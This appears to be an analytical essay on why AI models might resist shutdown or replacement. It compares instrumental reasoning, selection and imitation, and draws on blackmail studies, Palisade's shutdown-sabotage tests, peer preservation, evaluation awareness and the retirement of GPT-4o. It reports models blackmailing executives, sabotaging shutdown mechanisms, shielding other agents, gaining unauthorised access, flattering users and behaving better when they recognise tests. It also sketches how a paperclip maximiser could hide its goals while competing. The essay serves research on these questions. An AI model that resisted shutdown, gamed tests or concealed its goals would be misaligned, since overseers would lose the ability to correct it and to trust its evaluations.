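If there is only one robot, natural selection between systems predicts nothing, because there is no variation and the covariance in the Price equation is zero. If the robot has also never read human writing, imitation predicts nothing either. Selection inside training could still explain why the robot resists being switched off, but only if it encountered the off-switch during training and gained by disabling it. If such a robot resisted without ever having encountered the switch before, that would be strong evidence for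 instrumental reasoning.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out a gap in the usual instrumental argument: survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals without advancing its goals as a whole. A confident prediction that an agent will resist shutdown therefore requires knowing its other goals and how much weight each carries. Russell's robot is easier to predict than Gallow's Sia, whose desires were random, because Russell specified everything the robot wants.

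Resistance by this robot would only partly refute Boudry. He denies that intelligence leads to a "robust" drive for self-preservation, one that persists across contexts, and the robot's reason to survive ends once the coffee is made. But even without a lasting drive, the robot could kill someone who tried to stop it.

### A paperclip maximiser among fitter rivals

Hendrycks objects that the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's best-known example, would not be very fit because it would compete with AIs that did not share its "senseless obsessions". He thinks earlier writers reached extreme scenarios because they considered only physical and computational limits on an AI and ignored its rivals.

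Suppose two kinds of agent, paperclip maximisers and their rivals, start with equal resources. The rivals reinvest all their income and grow by 10% a month, while the maximisers spend a fifth of theirs on paperclips and grow by 8%. After five years the maximisers hold 25% of the total resources, and after ten years 10%. They may still want to survive as much as ever. Instrumental convergence correctly describes what they are trying to do, and selection correctly predicts that their share of resources will shrink.

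However, a maximiser that understood its position would stop making paperclips for now. It could reinvest everything, grow at 10% like its rivals, and begin production once no rivals were left to overtake it. While the competition lasted, its behaviour would look the same as that of an agent that valued only its own fitness. Freestone is right at least that a paperclip maximiser facing serious competition should put survival before making paperclips.

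This reply also weakens fitness convergence in the narrow sense. Hendrycks expects AIs that value anything besides fitness to lose. But values affect fitness only through behaviour, and a patient paperclip maximiser behaves like a pure competitor. It also has a reason to keep its values, since it would never make the paperclips if it stopped wanting them. Selection would favour a change of values only if the old ones put the agent at a disadvantage, for example because it occasionally lapsed into making paperclips or because potential allies distrusted it.

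The two kinds of convergence predict different things about AIs' goals. If agents protect their goals, a population of capable AIs should keep many different goals but pursue them by similar means, whereas if Hendrycks's narrow claim is correct, the goals themselves should become more alike.

### An agent that gives way to its copies

Hendrycks says that selfishness, in his sense, does not require self-preservation. Instead of hoarding power, an agent surrounded by competitors could do better by spending some of its resources on creating other agents that help it and one another. It would probably make them slightly different from itself, so that one weakness could not destroy them all. In a crisis it might sacrifice itself to save them, as a worker bee does when she stings an intruder and dies. Her sting is altruistic at the level of the individual but selfish at the level of information,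 because it protects relatives that carry much of the same genetic information.

Natural selection and instrumental convergence can both account for an agent that gives up its server so that five copies of it can continue. Bostrom's planners could make this sacrifice because software that can copy itself has more reason to protect its goals than to protect any particular copy.

The two explanations make different predictions when a successor has the agent's goal or its ancestry, but not both. Suppose a company offers to replace an agent with either of two successors. One comes from another firm and has an unrelated design, but it will pursue the agent's goal just as well. The other starts from the agent's own weights and keeps most of its habits, but the company has retrained it to pursue a different goal.

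An agent that plans for the sake of its goal should welcome replacement by an outsider that shares the goal and resist replacement by a descendant retrained to pursue a different one. If a disposition spread by helping its own lineage, a model with that disposition should favour the descendant, provided the descendant still carries it, because the outsider would not help it spread. A model that imitates people may object to both, because most human characters who face death are not comforted by the prospect of a replacement.

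### A product that is hard to remove but plans nothing

Unlike Russell's robot, the hospital scheduling program does not account for the possibility that someone might switch it off, so the instrumental argument does not apply to it. Selection can still make such programs common, because managers keep them when removing them is a nuisance.

Hendrycks counts several similar effects as selfish behaviour. An AI may help build a company or infrastructure that becomes so complicated that only AIs can run it. Another may help engineers develop better models that happen to be harder for people to understand. He acknowledges that AIs are often not the direct or only cause of such effects. He thinks this makes the effects difficult to counteract, because nobody can remove dependence by adjusting one model's training objective.

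Repeated laboratory tests of how the scheduling program responds to shutdown could find nothing wrong. A better test would measure how long a hospital needs to replace the program and what stops working in the meantime. The remedies also differ. Requiring vendors to let customers export their data would make the program easier to remove, but it would do little about a planner that resists shutdown.

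Trying to survive can also make survival less likely. If a chatbot pleads for its survival so often that it embarrasses its owners, they may retire it early. Selection would then remove a disposition that instrumental reasoning had produced, unless the chatbot learned when to keep quiet.

### Predictions for training and release

The explanations make different predictions at each stage of a model's life cycle. In the table, selection includes both the strengthening of patterns inside a model during training and people's choices between models.

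| Stage | Instrumental reasoning | Selection | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Little self-preservation, because the network has no goal beyond predicting text | Little, because training rewards only accurate prediction | Appears here first and varies with the training text |
| Reinforcement learning | Grows as tasks lengthen and the model understands what shutdown would prevent | Grows if avoiding interruption earns reward, and shrinks if it loses reward | Changes only if training changes the character the model plays |
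| Preference training | Becomes less visible if the model has a long-term goal and expects raters to object | Follows what raters reward, which may include charm | Follows the character that raters prefer |
| Release and retirement | Depends on whether the successor will pursue the same goal | Systems that are hard to give up last longer and have more imitators, even if they never resist | Pleas and threats resemble those in stories, whatever the successor's goal |
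| Self-copying agents | Copying stops when more copies would not help the goal | Traits that help agents copy themselves accumulate if the copies vary | Agents act out stories of escape but don't become better at it over generations |

Instrumental reasoning and selection are hardest to separate during reinforcement learning, because long tasks give a model both more to lose from shutdown and more chances to learn that interruption reduces reward. Developers could separate them by controlling the interruptions and asking which behaviour training would strengthen, as in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*.

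Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 for not finishing it. If something interrupts one task in ten, a model that always avoids interruption averages 1.0 and a model that never avoids it averages 0.9, so training strengthens the habit of avoiding it. If nothing ever interrupts a task, both models average 1.0 and training doesn't strengthen the habit. If a model trained without interruptions still resisted its first shutdown, it could not have learned to do so from reward for avoiding interruptions. It might instead have reasoned that resisting would help it finish its task, or copied the behavior from a story in its training data.

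Preference training is a poor way to decide between the two explanations, because raters give the same marks to a model that accepts shutdown whether it has a mild character or a long-term plan.

For self-copying agents, the prediction from natural selection depends on whether their copies vary. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation, although its environment has to supply the execution, training and sampling, as a host cell supplies the machinery for a virus. But a lineage that copies itself perfectly does not evolve, so an escaped model that duplicated its weights exactly could be dangerous immediately without becoming any better at escaping. If several different models escaped, selection could still favour the one that spread fastest, but only until it had displaced the others and no variation was left.

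An agent that foresaw the danger of making identical clones could restore the variation by deliberately redesigning its descendants. *Self-Replicating Language Models* distinguishes Darwinian evolution from "Lamarckian self-modification", in which a lineage inherits the traits it has acquired. Such redesign would fit Boudry and Friederich's point that natural selection matters less once AIs plan their own successors.

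### Observations that would tell them apart

The most direct experiment varies whether the task will still be finished after shutdown and keeps everything else the same. Suppose a model resists in 40% of trials when its work will go unfinished, but in only 10% when a capable successor will finish it. The instrumental explanation, that the model resists in order to get the task done, would naturally account for the 30-point difference, but something else would have to explain the remaining 10%. If the model resisted equally often in both conditions, the instrumental explanation would be hard to defend.

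A defender of imitation could reply that human characters also find it easier to leave when their work is in good hands. To answer this, experimenters would need to test goals that few stories cover, and goals that only shutdown can achieve. If a model's task is to free the memory it occupies, a model that plans toward its goal should readily accept shutdown, while one that imitates a frightened machine should still object. Experimenters could also rewrite a dramatic prompt as a routine maintenance notice with the same facts. If the resistance then disappears, it probably came from the story in the original prompt.

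Inherited behaviour should keep some quirks of its source. If several companies' models resist replacement by the same odd method, or use it even where it doesn't help them, they probably inherited it from a common source. Methods that suit each model's own situation more likely arose separately. A shared quirk doesn't prove that competition made the trait common, because the source could be the web, an older model's output or a rival's design.

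To detect selection in the market, researchers have to follow a population of models over time. Suppose three models each have a third of the market and resist shutdown in 10%, 20% and 30% of trials, for an average of 20%. A year later their successors have 20%, 30% and 50% of the market, and each resists 10 percentage points more often than its predecessor. The average is now 33%. If the successors had behaved like their predecessors, the shift in market share would have raised the average only to 23%. So 3 of the 13 points come from the covariance term of the Price equation and 10 from the transmission term.

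Even those three points would not show that customers kept the resistant models because they were resistant. Customers might have kept the most resistant model because it was also the best at programming. Testing this would require comparing equally capable models that differ in how hard they are to replace. The other ten points might come from longer tasks, from rewards for finishing them or from new stories in the training text, and only experiments on the models themselves could separate these causes.

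## What tests of shutdown and replacement show

Most of the direct evidence about AI self-preservation comes from staged tests in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down or replaced. The best-known test began as a safety check on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes Anthropic's description of the test. The model could read a company's emails, which implied that a newer AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

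### The blackmail study

The following month Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional firm, with instructions to serve American interests. The model then read that the firm was changing direction and that an executive, Kyle, would soon wipe the model and install one that shared the new agenda. In 100 trials per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 79% of the time.

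Fortune (2025) reported the researchers' argument that such similar behaviour in different companies' models pointed to a general risk. Anthropic also stressed that it had deliberately limited the models' choices. The rates therefore measure what these models did when they had few other ways to protect their goal or themselves, not how often an email agent would blackmail somebody in ordinary work.

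The researchers also tested the two pressures on the model separately. In one version, the firm's aims no longer matched the model's, but nobody planned to replace it. In another, the firm planned to replace the model, but their aims still matched. Many models used blackmail in each version, but they almost never did so when neither pressure was present.

An attachment to survival can't explain blackmail by a model that faces no threat of replacement. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals can, since the new direction would defeat the goal the model had been given. The instrumental argument has more trouble with the version that involved only a replacement, where many models blackmailed more often than in the control condition even when the emails made clear that the successor would pursue the same goal. A planner that cared only about American interests should have let an equally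 loyal successor take over, unless it doubted that the successor would be loyal. A model that was imitating a threatened character, or that placed some value on its own continuation, would have resisted anyway.

Instructions also made a large difference. In one comparison, adding a sentence or two telling the model not to jeopardise human safety or use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. The model still disobeyed these instructions in more than a third of trials.

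The successors of these models no longer behave this way in the original scenario. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. However, Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on made-up dilemmas similar to the test. In their experiments, this kind of training improved scores on the test without improving behaviour on a separate set of audits. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Opus 4.5's zero is therefore better evidence of a real change than Haiku 4.5's.

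The retrained models' explanations suggest what changed. In one transcript, a model trained on ethical advice considers five responses to its own decommissioning, including blackmail, raising concerns about the timetable and complying. It notes that decommissioning conflicts with its current goals, but complies because the company's leaders made the decision through a legitimate process. It adds that people should shut down an AI that would use blackmail to avoid shutdown.

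A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice. Taken at face value, though, this model accepts every premise of the instrumental argument and still doesn't resist, because it gives more weight to acting ethically than to finishing the job. Thorstad made the same point about robbing banks. On this reading, the model still has an instrumental reason to resist, and whether it does depends on how firmly training has fixed the weight it gives to ethics.

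### The shutdown script

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI, used a much less dramatic scenario than the blackmail one, which involves an affair and a deadline. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models a series of simple maths problems to fetch and solve one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The model had ordinary access to the computer it was working on, so it could interfere with the shutdown.

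In Palisade's first results, from spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 prevented its shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. When the instructions also told it to allow itself to be shut down, it still prevented shutdown in 7 of 100. The full study covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, at rates as high as 97% even when explicitly told not to interfere.

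Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team then rebuilt Palisade's test environment and read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. They concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, summarises the dispute in its account of a one-week replication project. It says Palisade reported that models bypass a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, while the DeepMind researchers blamed ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation.

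They tested this by changing what they told the model, with 1,000 trials of each version:

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Trials in which it went straight to shutdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown notice might come and it must comply | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
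| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% in the top row is the share of trials in which Gemini complied immediately. The DeepMind researchers counted anything else as a failure, including handing in answers early or looking at a file first, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The other 93% of trials were therefore not necessarily sabotage. Some of the improvement in the third row may come from a better understanding of how to comply. Gemini had sometimes stopped responding altogether because it treated that as the way to accept the shutdown, so the new instructions told it to keep requesting problems.

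The result in the fourth row is the most informative. If Gemini had strongly valued its own existence, it should have resisted at least sometimes when told it would be wiped and replaced. This message also resembled science fiction more than the others did, so imitation alone should also have produced some resistance. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all their trials as well, 500 for each version. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which could still mean 3,000 cases of resistance in a million such shutdowns.

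### Palisade's reply and the instrumental argument

Palisade had meanwhile published its own experiments with clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their environment and confirmed that it worked less well than their own. They took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to phrasing. But they had tested only three models, and Palisade's highest resistance rates came from a wider group, so a wording that works perfectly on Gemini 2.5 Pro may not work as well on Grok 4.

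Some of the instructions are also hard to call ambiguous. One critic asked what a person would do if told to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who came for their pen take it. Few people would hide the pen. Palisade found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put the most important rules. If the models were only unsure which instruction had priority, putting it there should have made them more likely to obey it.

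If the DeepMind researchers are right about the cause, however, their finding supports the modest form of the instrumental argument. On their account, Gemini tried to avoid shutdown because it would have prevented Gemini from finishing its task. It stopped trying once the task was done, as LeCun had said of the coffee robot.

The coffee calculation makes the point more exact. A model has reason to resist only if its expected loss from being shut down is greater than its expected loss from resisting, and in Palisade's set-up the notice makes shutdown practically certain. If the model places no value on an unfinished task, it resists unless it values obeying the shutdown instruction more than the whole task. The wording "This takes precedence over all other instructions" ranks obeying above the task, which "You must comply" does not.

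The two sides disagree more about what the results imply than about what happened. The DeepMind researchers see the danger as an accident caused by conflicting instructions, and they find it reassuring that a plain sentence can resolve the conflict. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, people can also use the instructions to limit those goals. Critics reply that shutdown is only one of many obstacles to finishing a task. A rule about shutdown won't stop the model from deceiving a colleague or taking resources it shouldn't have, and nobody can write a rule for every such shortcut. The problem also doesn't depend on the model having a lasting goal, since it could conclude in each new session that staying on would help with its assigned task.

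The critics' point about the number of shortcuts seems right as a matter of logic, but the experiments don't test it.

Researchers would learn more by training a model to pursue a goal, with no instruction in the prompt that a clearer one could override, and then trying to shut the model down.

The wording of the scenario also has some effect on resistance. Palisade found that models resisted more when the shutdown notice added that they would never run again. That sentence doesn't change the maths task or what the model loses by leaving it unfinished, so that loss can't explain the increase. Dramatic wording seems to increase resistance when the instruction to accept shutdown is weak, but to have little or no effect, at least on the three models that DeepMind's researchers tested, when the instruction is clear.

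### How much reinforcement learning explains

Palisade's first results hinted that reinforcement learning contributes to shutdown resistance. Three OpenAI models trained heavily with this method sometimes prevented shutdown despite being instructed to allow it. Codex-mini did so in 12 of 100 trials, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Palisade suggested that training on maths and programming problems might have rewarded models more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions.

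This is plausible, and it fits the finding by Højmark and colleagues that o3 became more responsive during training to what it believed its grader rewarded. But it rests on a comparison between companies, whose models differ in data, safety training and much else. Anthropic and Google also used reinforcement learning. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to run the shutdown test on versions of one model saved at several points in its training.

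The nearest thing to a controlled result suggests that more reinforcement learning can instead reduce the behaviour, if it rewards the right things in varied enough settings. Kutasov and colleagues added tools to the exercises that teach Claude to refuse harmful requests, although no exercise required the model to use them. Its behaviour in the blackmail scenario and two similar tests then improved faster during reinforcement learning. They don't claim that their methods would protect a model from training that rewards cheating, the kind Palisade had in mind.

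### Models that protect other models

An agent with a task has an instrumental reason to protect itself but no general reason to protect another agent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Nicholas Crispino and colleagues tested whether models would do so anyway. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, simulated office tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent. Nobody asked the models to protect this agent, and they had only a record of how it had treated them.

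Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the other agent's shutdown in 15% of trials when the record described that agent as uncooperative, and almost always when it described the agent as cooperative. Gemini 3 Pro rarely interfered with its own shutdown when it worked alone, but did so in 31% of trials on average when another agent was present. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, objected openly that shutting down the other agent would be unethical, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it.

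A planner might protect a colleague that it expected to need later. That could explain some of the difference between cooperative and uncooperative agents, but not why a model would protect an uncooperative one. It also doesn't explain why having a colleague would make Gemini 3 Pro more protective of itself. Imitation explains both more easily. People in stories stand by loyal friends, and a record of past kindness prompts the model to continue that kind of story.

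The results look like the reciprocity Hendrycks expected between AI systems, but models could have learned this behaviour from human writing without any competition between AI systems. If a disposition had spread because it protected the lineage of models that carried it, a model should favour a close relative, such as another copy of itself, over an unrelated model with an equally good record. Such favouritism would be much better evidence of selection than a preference for helpful colleagues.

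### What newer models do

By late 2026, blackmail to stay in service was no longer the main worry about leading models. In Anthropic's follow-up to the blackmail study, agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was standing in for them, all of which can happen without a threat of shutdown.

Real incidents that summer fit the same pattern. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because a contractor's test environment wrongly gave them internet access. In separate testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions. In all these cases the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally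 limit hacking. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

These incidents are relevant to the instrumental argument, although nobody was trying to shut the models down, so they are not examples of self-preservation. The argument depends on a model pursuing its task strongly enough to override other considerations. A model that will break into a computer to finish an exercise might also treat a shutdown as an obstacle. The incidents also conflict with the idea that models misbehave only when a prompt casts them as a threatened machine.

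In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from very low to low. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Models that recognise a test

Every result so far depends on the model behaving in a test as it would outside one. Anthropic's 2025 study gave an early reason to doubt this. The researchers sorted Claude Opus 4's trials by whether it had written that the scenario was real or that it was a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the trials it described as real and in 6.5% of those it described as tests. The gap is very large, but this was not a controlled comparison, since the same features that made a trial seem real might also have made blackmail more likely.

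Such a gap can make a model look safer than its predecessor when it has only become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 20% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 1% = 12.4%. If its successor has the same dispositions but recognises 90% of the tests, they will measure 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%, although the rate outside the laboratory will still be 20%.

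Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In 33% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply at once in the maths environment, it had considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. Failures after an advance warning were rarer, but Gemini had considered this possibility in 89% of them. It often suspected that the real puzzle was to finish the maths despite the notice. Resistance of this kind is weak evidence of what the model would do if it believed that somebody really wanted to turn it off.

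Newer models recognise tests more often. Anthropic measured this in Mythos 5.2, one of two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from its behavioural audit. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

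A score of 6 means that the investigator could connect the model's awareness to something it did, but it doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's other results. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it. A model that did so could recognise every test without making the results any less reliable. The 43% therefore matters only to the extent that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it recognises a test, which is what cheema wants Anthropic to measure.

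Another weakness of the blackmail scenario is that it is well known. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the study, so their pretraining data could not have included it. The training text of models pretrained since then may include the study, hundreds of news reports about it and discussions of the right answer. A blackmail rate of zero on that test in late 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than a rate of zero on a new test with the same structure.

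### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has twice raised these problems with Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR warned that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the alignment assessment on which Anthropic's report relied.

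Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Besides test results, its case for low risk relies on arguments that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if it had not been.

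In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but they attributed that level mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

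The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their reasoning matters for self-preservation because a limit on ability protects only temporarily. A model that accepts shutdown because it gives weight to its operators' wishes may keep accepting it as it becomes more capable, but one that accepts it because resistance would fail has a reason to resist once it could succeed. Tests in which the model has no realistic chance of success can't show which reason it has for accepting shutdown.

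Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks after the review. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low, but he called Anthropic's way of deciding whether a slightly better model has crossed a risk threshold "a function of vibes".

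## What the spread and retirement of released models show

Tests on single models can't show whether a tendency to resist shutdown makes a model last longer or attract more imitators. The histories of released models are better evidence, and the best-documented case is GPT-4o. OpenAI released it in May 2024, withdrew it in August 2025, brought it back within days because users protested, and removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

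### The April 2025 update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times after its release, partly to adjust its personality. For the April 25, 2025 update, the company added a reinforcement learning reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company thought that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that the users' ratings had probably made the shift worse.

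The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of them tracked flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and released the update, then began reversing it within three days.

Selection acted twice here. During training, ratings strengthened whatever pleased people, and the trial then helped the more flattering version reach release. Both stages rewarded approval rather than staying in service. Boudry could call this domestication, since he says market pressure makes AI systems obedient "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". But OpenAI had not wanted this much flattery and discovered it only after release, much as farmers discovered the poison in their new potatoes.

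### The protest that brought GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) traces users' resistance to losing GPT-4o to two causes. Some had built it into their work and were less productive without it. Others regarded it as a companion and grieved. The study also found that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a protest about fairness. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the largest group of posts concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. It contained 17,335 posts, about 30% of those the researchers could classify.

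OpenAI (2026) gave similar reasons for restoring the model: some subscribers needed more time to move their work elsewhere, and they preferred its warmth and conversational style. This closely resembles Hendrycks's example of a system that stays in use because people find it hard to give up. The model remained available for about six more months. The reason one model outlasts another is usually hard to determine, but in this case the company said it had acted on users' complaints.

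This explanation does not require GPT-4o to have foreseen its withdrawal or wanted to prevent it. The model's appeal may also be only part of the reason it was restored. If much of the protest was about the loss of choice, a less charming model withdrawn just as abruptly might also have been restored.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. If that figure covers all users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among the subscribers who could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Either way, a devoted minority had delayed the retirement without preventing it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists the model as still available to software developers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT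 users are building DIY versions*, reported that fans were building their own replacements.

### Whether later models inherited the trait

Each step in GPT-4o's history meets some of Lewontin's conditions better than others.

| Step | Variation | Differential fitness | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 update | Two versions of GPT-4o | Test users liked the new one, so OpenAI released it | Little, because OpenAI reversed the update |
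| Return in August 2025 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Users' attachment kept GPT-4o in service | Not yet tested, because the same model returned |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | New designs | OpenAI imitated what users had liked | Warmth, by deliberate design |
| Retirement in February 2026 | GPT-4o and newer models | Most users had moved to GPT-5.2 | Fans' copies and continued access for developers |

OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's fans "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered friendlier styles and let users adjust the model's warmth. This counts as inheritance by Hendrycks's definition, because GPT-4o's success led OpenAI to build the same quality into later models. It is unclear how closely those models resembled GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, reports that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic" but, as its title indicates,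 does not attribute this to a change in empathy.

There is less evidence that later models inherited GPT-4o's ability to survive a retirement decision. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026. Feedback from the August protest had shaped that model, so it was in service for at most seven months, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Users' long history with GPT-4o helped protect it, and a new model has no such history at release, however warm its manner.

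The case is therefore good evidence of differential fitness and weaker evidence of retention. Users wanted GPT-4o's warmth and OpenAI wanted to stop serving the model, but neither had set out to produce an AI that was hard to retire. This fits Darwin's "unconscious selection", in which breeders change a breed without intending to, better than it fits natural selection in the wild.

### Retirement by timetable

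In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models that it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Users become fond of particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. Most speculatively, a model might have morally relevant preferences about its own retirement.

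Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In the trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement and asked for better support for users who would miss it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen no other AI company go this far.

Anthropic hopes that a model with less to fear from retirement will have less reason to resist it. In the coffee calculation, this raises the value of being switched off. It should work on a model that aims to preserve its weights, but do little for one that aims to finish a task, because storing the weights doesn't get the task done. The company also notes that in tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence especially when its replacement would not share its values. Storing the weights would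 give such a model only a chance of returning someday, and in the meantime its successor would act on different values.

The policy gives resistant models no advantage over docile ones, since Anthropic keeps the weights of both. Its timetable doesn't seem to favour either kind. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least a year of service for recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.2, and earlier models have stayed in service slightly longer than that.

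| Model | Released | Leaves service | Months in service | Blackmail in Anthropic's original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 14 | 0% |

If a willingness to resist replacement had helped models stay in service, Claude Opus 4 should have lasted longer than the other two. A comparison of three models can't rule out a small effect. But when a company retires models mainly by age and expense, little selection of any kind can occur.

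Anthropic made a notable exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 after about 22 months but kept available to paying users of its website. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic explains that many users and researchers loved the model's character, and that it had been the company's best-aligned model when it came out. When asked about its retirement, Opus 3 said it was at peace with it but hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. The company also gave it a newsletter, whose essays could end up in the training text of later models. Both GPT-4o and Opus 3 stayed available longer because people were fond of them, and neither model had to resist anything.

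### Personas that users copied

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbot characters that spread even though they had no weights of their own. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found many people who believed they had awakened a conscious being inside a chatbot. These characters, which Lopez calls spiral personas, wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Most had started in GPT-4o.

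Users helped the personas spread. They posted "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar character in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that recorded a character so that it could continue elsewhere. Some moved a persona to another company's model, often at the chatbot's suggestion. Users also published manifestos, partly so that the text would enter the training data of future models. When Lopez tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, about half produced a similar character.

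Of the examples from released systems, this one comes closest to evolution without a breeder. The prompts differ, people copy some more than others, and the copies tend to produce similar personas. The personas were also self-preserving in an unusual sense. If a model's weights were deleted, a user who had saved a persona could load it into another model, and many personas described the end of a conversation as something like death.

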